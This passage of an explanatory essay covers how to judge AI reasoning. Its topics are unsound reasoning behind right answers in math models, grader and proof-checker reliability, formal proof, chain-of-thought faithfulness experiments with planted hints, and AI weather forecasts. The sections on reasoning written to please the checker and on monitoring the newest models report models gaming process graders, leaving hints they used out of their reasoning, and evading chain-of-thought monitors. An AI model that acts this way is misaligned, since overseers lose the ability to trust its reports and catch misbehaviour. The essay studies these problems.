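Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured soundness directly. They gave competition problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained by rewarding right answers. Mathematics graduate students with experience of competitions then judged the reasoning, and three of them reviewed each judgement in turn. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. The results for the 146 problems with a definite answer were:

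| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models got 80.1% of the answers right but reasoned soundly on only 39.7% of the problems. Even when an answer was right, the probability that the reasoning was sound was therefore only about 50%, compared with about 40% overall. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a right answer was no evidence of sound reasoning. This is plausible for problems where the answer is easy to guess from small cases and the hard part is proving that the guess always holds.

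Faults differ in how much they matter, and a strict standard counts them all. Four annotators working with Mang and colleagues sorted the faults in right-answer solutions from a small model, also trained by rewarding right answers:

| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0, but x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
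| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | After some confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

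One extra line could repair the division by x, but a miracle step is harder to fix because the solution has no argument where it needs one. In one case, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfied an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the right pair without deriving it. It checked this pair for only one value of n, and its argument that no other pair would work contained a miscalculation.

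Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could reach such answers without reasoning. They had it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On the benchmark whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. When the model had used miracle steps on a problem, the list included the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with the other faults. Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a likely cause, though a model could also narrow the possibilities by partial reasoning.

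Four larger models from 2025 had the same problem less often. The team tested them on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only by unsound reasoning. Unsound reasoning appeared in 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, since the team chose questions that invite unsound solutions.

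Mang and colleagues then trained the small model with a rubric reward model, which compares a whole solution with criteria written for that problem and penalises faults such as miracle steps. They gave the model 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 American competition, the AIME:

| Training reward | Problems with at least one right answer | Problems with at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
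| Right answers only | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Miracle steps also became 71% less common. But to use one of these sound solutions, someone would still have to find it among 1,024 attempts, so the grader's reliability matters as well as the model's.

### How reliable the graders are

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, used college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering to build a test for graders. In an initial sample of AI solutions, 16.98% had a right answer but a flawed derivation. That share is of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the half that Guo and colleagues found among solutions with right answers.

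To find difficult cases for the benchmark, the team had one model grade each solution eight times and kept only the solutions whose grades varied. Eighteen experts then labelled these 2,530 solutions. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 88.56% of them correctly, while a program that only compares final answers got 65.93%.

Judging a derivation was harder than judging an answer. Claude Opus 4.5, used without extended reasoning, correctly judged 89.55% of final answers but only 78.91% of whole solutions. The benchmark leaves out the easy cases, so these error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary solutions. However, every problem in it has a known answer, which an evaluator of an open problem would not have.

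Wang and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it only when a grader accepted both the answer and the derivation. It scored 7 to 9 percentage points higher on three sets of competition problems than a model rewarded for the answer alone. A grader's accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted how much it helped in training.

Graders are likely to do worse on rare achievements than on routine work. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and grade each other's solutions. The graders accepted correct solutions less often when the problem was hard, and missed more errors when a stronger model had made them. A grader could easily make either mistake on a claimed proof of a famous conjecture, because the problem is very hard and the system that produced the proof is very capable. The study used older models and defined a correct solution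 by its final answer, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current graders of proofs.

### An algorithm for checking research proofs

In the First Proof challenge of early 2026, AI systems tried to prove research-level results that mathematicians had already proved but whose proofs they had kept encrypted. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, one researcher says the team estimated that its model had solved at least five problems. But Scientific American reported that soon after the organisers revealed their proofs, experts began to question several AI solutions that had at first seemed credible.

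Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, used proofs from this challenge to test an AI agent that checks one step at a time. The agent doesn't simply look for mistakes. It tries to write out each step in full, on the theory that an invalid step will be impossible to complete. For a step with conclusion a, it looks for three sets of statements that satisfy

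Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ a, using only the rules in T

- Γ contains the assumptions and earlier results that the step takes from the proof itself.
- Σ contains results from outside the proof, such as published theorems.
- T contains routine facts and rules of logic.
- The symbol ⊢ means that the conclusion follows.

The agent then works through the proof as follows:

1. Split the proof into small steps and mark each one "open".
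2. Choose the most important open step and write it out in detail, listing everything it uses.
3. Mark the step "verified" if the argument is complete and every outside result has a proof or an exact source, and applies to this case.
4. If the step contains several arguments, split it and mark the parts "open".
5. Mark the step "flawed" only after finding a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. Then check again whether the fault is a real error or a quibble about wording. Reopen the step if it is a quibble, and reject the proof if it is real.
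6. Accept the proof when every step is verified. Reject it after five rounds in a row without progress.

A proof can therefore fail even if the agent never finds a mistake in it. This is appropriate when accepting a false proof would do more harm than delaying a true one.

Sun tested the agent on 10 invalid proofs and 11 valid ones, and compared it with simpler ways of using the same or similar models. The figures are averages over three runs:

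| Method | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 7.67 | 8.33 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 8 | 7.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Step-checking agent | 10 | 8 |

The agent found the flaw in all ten invalid proofs. It classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same total as the much simpler method of reading one sentence at a time, so its advantage is that it accepted no invalid proofs. Sun calls accepting an invalid proof a "false negative", because the checker has failed to detect a flaw. Mang and colleagues call a right answer with unsound reasoning a "false positive", because an answer-only grader wrongly passes it.

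The evidence for a perfect detection rate is weak. With ten detections out of ten, the usual 95% confidence interval extends down to 69%, since a checker that detects 69% of invalid proofs would still detect all ten about 2.5% of the time (0.69¹⁰). The proofs were also public, and although Sun discarded runs whose logs showed contact with First Proof material, this can't rule out memorisation during training. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got all 21 right when asked only to find flaws or gaps, and Sun suspects it had learned from online discussion of the challenge.

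The three valid proofs that the agent rejected relied on unstated conventions. One divided by quantities that specialists normally take to be positive, but its stated assumptions allowed them to be zero. An expert could settle that in a minute, so even a mistaken rejection can give an expert a useful question to answer.

### Why the checker's errors matter most for rare achievements

Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsound proofs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. How far anyone should trust a proof that it accepts depends on how many of the submitted proofs were sound to begin with. For every 1,000 submissions:

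| Sound submissions | Sound proofs accepted | Unsound proofs accepted | Probability that an accepted proof is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (80%) | 720 | 20 | 0.97 |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 0.08 |

The same checker that works well on homework is close to useless on problems that systems almost never solve. Its acceptance always multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 0.9/0.1, or 9. This raises odds of 1 to 99 only to 1 to 11, so trusting the solution requires much stronger evidence.

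When sound proofs are rare, a checker improves much more by accepting fewer unsound proofs than by rejecting fewer sound ones. Suppose 10% of submissions are sound, and a checker accepts 90% of the sound proofs and 10% of the unsound ones. The probability that an accepted proof is sound is then 0.50. Accepting every sound proof would raise that probability only to 0.53, while accepting 1% of unsound proofs instead of 10% would raise it to 0.91.

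This is why the uncertainty about Sun's agent matters. Suppose it accepts 8 out of 11 sound proofs, as in the test, and 10% of submissions are sound. If it catches every unsound proof, every proof it accepts is sound. If it catches only 69% of them, about 21% of the proofs it accepts are sound. Ten unsound proofs are too few to distinguish between these two cases.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a checker will accept an unsound proof. If a system writes 1,000 unsound proofs of the same conjecture, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of them will accept about ten. A second checker with a 90% detection rate could raise the probability that an accepted proof is sound from 0.50 to 0.90, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. Checkers built on similar models may share errors.

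### Formal proof

The strongest form of step-by-step checking uses a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or an AI system writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows by fixed rules. Because the program applies these rules rather than estimating whether a step looks right, confident wording doesn't affect the result. The risk that it accepts an invalid proof of the formal statement is close to zero.

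Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone instead writes that, for every even number n above 2, there are numbers p and q such that if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n. This looks similar but is trivially true. If p and q are both 4, the "if" part is false because 4 isn't prime, which makes the whole if-then statement true for any n. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

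An expert therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. This is usually far less work than checking a long proof, but it still relies on human judgement. Formalisation also depends on libraries of definitions and theorems that people maintain, and Sun notes that these libraries limit how much advanced mathematics current systems can formalise.

Formal checking can also test reasoning more generally. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write, check and complete proofs in a simple notation that a program can grade. The paper cites a reported score of 99.5% for o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, where only the final answer counts. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, o4-mini scored 6% and a related model, o3, scored 22%. Models also often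 wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same steps in isolation. This may help explain why Sun's agent found flaws that the same model missed when it read whole proofs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed either claim at the time of that report,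 and the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others within a day of releasing them, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two depended on it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

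Three withdrawals out of 722 papers don't give a useful estimate of the error rate, because outside experts had hardly begun to read the manuscripts. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, and a representative said about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

After the withdrawals, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. For these, experts mainly need to check whether the formal statements match the manuscripts' claims and whether the results are new and important. For the rest, someone needs to check the argument itself. Until then, how much to trust them depends on how often the model's proofs are sound and how well OpenAI filtered out the unsound ones, as in the calculation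 above.

Reading the steps may be slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have sent it "straight into the bin". The article's author also consulted GPT-5.6 Sol, which called at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the result, because model graders in the study by Zhou and colleagues often rejected correct solutions to hard problems.

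The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the manuscripts came from one standard procedure, but that the work on the zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture did not, and that people edited the zeta manuscript for readability. Those two results will be poor evidence of how often the standard procedure succeeds, even if experts confirm them.

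By mid-October, the manuscripts were still awaiting independent scrutiny, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI's figures, also given in the article, are that the model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution the company claimed in September and 17 more on formalising and verifying it. If those figures are typical, it would be reasonable to expect a formal proof with any claim that an AI has solved a famous problem, at least in fields where the necessary definitions exist.

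### Reasoning written to please the checker

A common objection to process-based verification is that rewarding a model for steps a grader approves encourages reasoning that looks good to the grader, whether or not it is valid. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on the scores of a process reward model can exploit its systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a learned grader of steps brings back a weakness that automatic answer-checking had removed. The model being trained may learn to persuade such a grader, which it can't do with an answer key.

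Choosing the best of many solutions has a similar effect even without further training, because the highest score may go to the solution that best fools the grader. Lightman and colleagues tried to reduce this risk when training their grader by having people mark the faulty steps in solutions that it rated highly but that had wrong answers. In a smaller experiment, which used a large model in place of the human labellers, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random. But the method needs problems with known answers, and it can find only the kinds of convincing errors that current models already make.

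*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes checking steps with a program instead of a learned grader. Each operation declares the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it must return, and the program checks every step against that declaration. Style can't influence the check, but an error can still pass if the declaration doesn't cover it. For example, a step that returns the wrong age for a patient could still pass a check for a whole number. Lean avoids this gap for mathematical proofs because it checks the whole argument, but most diagnoses and forecasts can't be written as formal proofs.

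Wang and colleagues' method rewards a solution only if both the answer and the derivation pass. This offers some protection on problems with known answers, because a model that fools the grader of steps still has to get the answer right. An open conjecture has no known answer to check against, so it lacks this protection.

The objection is a good reason not to trust a score from the grader a developer used for training or selection. It is a weaker reason to go back to checking only answers, since an answer-only grader would reward the cancelled 6s every time. An evaluator can use a grader the developer never had access to, or ask human experts. Developers use learned graders largely because expert checking is too expensive for millions of solutions, but the cost matters much less when checking one important result.

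Human experts can determine whether a proof is valid without knowing how the system found it. The stated reasons for a diagnosis or a forecast can be plausible without guaranteeing the conclusion, so it also matters whether the system used those reasons to reach its answer.

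## Finding out what a system relied on

A proof's validity doesn't depend on how a system found it. But when a system gives reasons for a diagnosis or a forecast, those reasons justify trusting its next answer only if it used them to reach the current one.

Suppose a system reads a chest X-ray, reports pneumonia, and cites a shadow in the left lung as its reason. A radiologist confirms the shadow and agrees that it suggests pneumonia. If the system relied on the shadow, it will probably recognise pneumonia in similar patients at other hospitals. But it may have recognised the hospital from a metal marker, like the detector described earlier, and added the shadow as an explanation afterwards. The explanation would still be medically sound, but it would be no reason to expect a correct answer at a hospital with different markers.

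Faithfulness is the degree to which a system's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Researchers have tested it mostly on language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering.

### Planting a hint

It is hard to find out everything that influenced an answer, but researchers can add one influence themselves and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. They found that a suggestion from a supposed expert often changed a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a newer version of the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download:

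1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. Pick a wrong option at random, say C, and ask again with a hint that points to C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer switches to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.
5. Divide the number of acknowledgements by the number of switches.

The two prompts differ only in the hint, so a switch to C is good evidence that the hint caused it.

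Young took the six kinds of hint from a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When the Anthropic team rewarded a model for using the hints during training, the model used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

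The newer models did better on average. Young found 10,276 switches, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint claims | Switches | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
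| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

(Young left out the sixth hint, which moved the planted answer to the top of the list, because it caused few switches and added no text for the reasoning to mention.)

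These rates depend heavily on the grading method. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as a professor believing something, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. It put the overall rate at 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under Sonnet's grading. The reasoning therefore often seems to have mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice what Anthropic found, and Young thinks more explicit hints partly explain the difference.

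An evaluator can use such a rate to judge how strongly a missing mention suggests that a system didn't use a shortcut. Suppose a system is equally likely to have used a certain shortcut or not, and its reasoning doesn't mention it. If systems that use the shortcut mention it 25% of the time, the omission lowers the probability that this system used it only from 0.50 to 0.43. If they mention it 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.09. But researchers measure these rates with hints they write into the prompt, and nobody knows whether models mention shortcuts they picked up in training as often.

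What an evaluator learns also depends on which text they read. Young searched for hint-related keywords and found them in about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keywords are a crude measure, but the gap is so large that a physician who sees only the final explanation would probably miss most of what the chain of thought reveals.

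### Hints that take work to use

A model can copy an answer planted as a hint without writing anything down. But if the hint gives the answer only as the result of a long calculation, the model may have to do the calculation in its chain of thought, where people can see it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this pattern in Gemini models in 2025. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the experiment on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, 2026). They gave each model 60 science questions that it could normally answer correctly.

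The measure was how often a model switched to the planted answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that needed a calculation, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always mentioned them.

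Dhoot and colleagues point out that the experiment cannot distinguish a model that failed to work out the hint from one that worked it out but didn't act on it. They also tried hints that some models could work out without writing anything. Even then, models followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Models therefore seem to show their working partly out of a habit learned in training, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that further training could remove it.

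This is reassuring about long, deliberate plans, which need a lot of working, but less so about shortcuts, which are usually simple. Recognising a hospital's marker or remembering a published answer is more like reading a planted answer than doing a long calculation.

### Changing the reasoning

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint experiment treats every omission as unfaithful. A doctor who explains a diagnosis by the patient's cough and fever may not mention that a colleague suggested it. The explanation is incomplete, but the cough and fever could still have been real reasons.

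An alternative is to change the stated reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks. Zaman and Srivastava applied two tests of this kind to cases that the hint experiment had labelled unfaithful. They used mainly small models:

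- They replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and asked for the answer again, with the hint still in the prompt. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one kind of hint.
- They retrained the model to forget one step of its reasoning, then asked for the answer without any written reasoning. If forgetting any of the steps changed the answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the cases they could test this way passed.

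The two tests often disagreed. Compared with the Llama models, Gemma-3-4b did better when the team replaced its reasoning and worse when they made it forget steps.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the stated reasons were false. A model may have two good reasons and need only one, or it may have gone through the same steps before writing them down.

A changed answer can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a hint points to C, and the model writes three paragraphs in favour of C without mentioning the hint. If removing the paragraphs changes the answer to B, they affected the answer, so the reasoning counts as faithful on this test. But a reader still wouldn't learn why the paragraphs favoured C. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning, and found that some of the effect of unmentioned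 hints went through the reasoning. They take this as evidence that the reasoning is more than an excuse made up afterwards. That seems right, but an evaluator who needs to know about the hint still couldn't learn about it from the reasoning.

They also found that asking repeatedly can bring an omitted hint to light. When a professor's opinion had changed Gemma's answer, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned it was close to 90%. That sounds high, but if every attempt has the same chance r of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

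1 − (1 − r)¹⁶

which is already 0.89 when r is 0.13. So reading one explanation would usually miss the hint. Repeating the question helped little with hints hidden in data tags or in the formatting. Still, it is a cheap precaution on a rare task, because an evaluator who has only one case can ask about it as often as they like.

### Monitoring the newest models

Developers also care about written reasoning because they use it to catch misbehaving systems. Monitorability is how well an observer, human or automatic, can tell from the reasoning what a system is doing. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since the reasoning can leave out many influences as long as it reveals the ones the observer is looking for. A July 2025 position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere called monitorability a new and fragile opportunity, according to TNW (2026).

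An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that most leading models could be monitored fairly well but not perfectly. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, did not make monitoring much harder.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The model card calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

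According to OpenAI, the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what Astra can do than what it normally does. The company found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But the decline seems to have continued. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the later GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

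Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers who studied why this happened point to newer models' ability to solve more hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps, as well as to the models' architecture, their training and the wish to save computing power. Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers several times, which lets a model do more computation before it writes each word. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

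OpenAI's tests concern sabotage and similar misbehaviour, not whether a diagnosis was based on a metal marker. But if a model writes down less of its working, an evaluator has less to check for either purpose. Dhoot and colleagues did not test Astra, and they found that the tasks that force a model to show its working vary between models. An evaluator who wants to rely on a new model's stated reasons should therefore repeat the hint experiment on that model.

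### Looking inside the model

Another source of evidence is the model's internal activity. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. It is difficult to work out what these numbers represent.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. Here the inputs are activations and the outputs are the words the model may later write. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures each activation's average effect on later output across many contexts. The lens can then identify the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", including ones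 it never writes.

For example, suppose a model reads a patient's file and concludes that the patient is gravely ill. It cites a blood test as its reason, but the file also contains the address of a hospice. If the lens shows that the concept "hospice" was active while the model was working on its answer, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the model used a shortcut that its explanation didn't mention.

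The Anthropic team argues that these concepts work somewhat like the global workspace in a theory of the human brain, which holds that a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the concepts to a plan that a person can describe, unlike the unnoticed adjustments that keep the person upright. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists known for developing the theory, discussed the work with the team before publication. They say in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

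Whether or not the comparison with the brain is right, it suggests a serious limit on what an evaluator can find with the lens. If most of a model's processing happens outside the workspace, a shortcut could happen there too. The lens picks up things that the model is ready to put into words, and an association between a certain image texture and disease may never become one of them.

Another limit is that the concept in the hospice example could have been active without affecting the conclusion, since a careful doctor would also notice the address. To find out, the evaluator would have to suppress that activity and see whether the answer changed, much like removing a step from the written reasoning. The lens also relies on averages over many contexts, so it may be less accurate in a very unusual one, which a rare case is likely to be. Finally, using it requires access to the model's activations,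 which companies rarely give outsiders for their leading models.

### Forecasts that come without reasons

An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts a later state, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead, then repeats this step to forecast further out. Its output includes no reasons, but evaluators can still check whether the predicted weather obeys the laws of physics.

One check uses geostrophic balance. Away from the ground and the equator, the force that pushes air towards low pressure roughly balances the effect of the Earth's rotation, so the large-scale wind blows along lines of equal pressure at a speed of about

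v = Δp ÷ (ρ f Δx)

- Δp is the difference in pressure across a distance Δx.
- ρ is the density of the air, about 1 kg/m³ at a height of 2 km.
- f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, about 0.0001 per second at middle latitudes.

If the pressure changes by 100 pascals over 100 km, the wind should be about 10 m/s. A forecast with that pressure pattern and winds of 4 m/s over a whole region would be suspect. Evaluators can also check whether the model creates or destroys air, or predicts something impossible. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI forecasts of negative rainfall.

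These checks compare one part of a forecast with another, so they work before the event and without any record of similar events. That makes them especially useful for rare disasters.

Physics-based models have such balances built in, whereas AI models can only learn them from data. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) calls the built-in balances "innate behaviour" and the learned ones "acquired traits". It cites Bonavita (2024), who found that AI models could get good error scores without behaving in a physically realistic way.

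One reason is that squared error rewards blurring. Suppose a storm raises the wind by 20 m/s at one town, and a forecast puts the storm at the next town instead. It is wrong by 20 m/s at both towns, for a total squared error of 800. A forecast with no storm gets 400. A forecast of 10 m/s extra at both towns gets only 200, even though such weather was never likely.

Developers have since reduced the faults that Bonavita found, according to McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, but their own comparison shows that blurring remains. They collected 10-day forecasts for 2024 from weather services around the world. By day 10, all the AI models had too little energy in wind patterns smaller than about 2,000 km. The China Meteorological Administration's model had the smallest temperature errors of the AI models after day 7, but its winds had lost energy even in patterns about 8,000 km across. Its forecasts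 therefore looked more like an average of many possible futures than like any one of them. Most of these models were trained to minimise squared error. Bröcker and colleagues note that some newer AI ensembles blur very little.

### The missing butterfly effect

Evaluators can also check how errors grow by running a forecast twice from almost identical starting conditions and measuring how quickly the two runs diverge. In physics-based models, tiny differences grow extremely fast, because small, short-lived motions such as those in a thunderstorm soon disturb larger ones. Because of this butterfly effect, each improvement in measuring today's weather improves the forecast less than the last. In 2023 Selz and Craig found that AI models don't reproduce the effect, because small differences in their forecasts grow too slowly.

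In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether this is a fault. They first trained AI models to run backwards and "predict" earlier weather. This should be practically impossible, for much the same reason that nobody can tell from a cup of white coffee how the milk was poured in. Yet their model was skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

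They trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. To test this, they used a set of equations called Lorenz 96, in which 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small disturbances. Like AI weather models, networks trained on widely spaced snapshots of only the slow variables forecast accurately, could run backwards and had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on complete data behaved more like the real equations, in that small errors grew quickly and backward runs failed. However, their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

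The team found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which exists in four versions that differ in how far each step moves ahead:

| Version | Days of skilful forecasts | Growth of very small errors |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour steps | 9.3 | Slow |
| 1-hour steps | 2.0 | Fast, nearer to a physics-based model |

This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz 96. The 1-hour version has to run 24 times as often to cover the same period, so its own errors have more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that it produced more small-scale variation than real data contain, which they call a warning sign. They don't claim it has the true butterfly effect.

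They conclude that leaving out the small motions helps the model predict large weather patterns a few days ahead, because it learns the average effect of those motions without the rapid errors they cause. But they consider the omission a flaw when the model is meant to represent how the atmosphere works.

### Whether trust in rare events requires realistic physics

The argument for requiring realism is that past success is a weaker guide for AI models than for physics-based ones. Bröcker and colleagues argue that if a physics-based model handles one storm correctly, its equations give us reason to expect it to handle the next one correctly too, whereas an AI model that shows the right balance in every case tested may lose it in an unfamiliar one. Storm Ciarán, which hit the UK and Europe in November 2023, illustrates the concern. AI models generally predicted its path well but underestimated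 its winds, even though storms that form in a similar way are common in the training data. How such models handle a storm with no close precedent is still unknown. Hassanzadeh and colleagues wonder whether the missing small motions help explain why AI models struggle with unprecedented extremes, but they did not test this.

Physics-based models are not fully realistic either. Many leave out sound waves on purpose, because these take a lot of computing and hardly affect the weather, and even established models have trouble accounting for all the energy in the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that an AI model is not wrong just because its results differ from those of a physics-based one. AI models can also learn from similar events in other parts of the world, so weather that is unprecedented in one city may not be entirely new to them. The two newer AI ensembles described earlier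 also gave better probabilities of record heat than a physics-based ensemble, even though one of them, GenCast, lacks the butterfly effect.

Realism seems to matter most when the missing physics affects the quantity people need. A model that blurs small features can still predict a hurricane's path, because large weather patterns steer the storm, but it tends to underestimate the strongest winds near the centre. A failed check is therefore a good reason to distrust only the forecasts that depend on the missing physics. Passing a check is weaker evidence, since the model may have learned the balance only for familiar weather.

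Some weather services now use an AI model to set the large-scale pattern and a physics-based model to fill in the rest. In the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, these combined models kept much more realistic small-scale winds than the AI models that guided them, but their temperature errors were 0.1 to 0.2°C larger.

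## Testing on varied and altered cases

An evaluator who can't tell what a system relied on can test it again on an altered case. This is a test case changed in a known way so that a competent system should respond differently from a system that relies on a shortcut.

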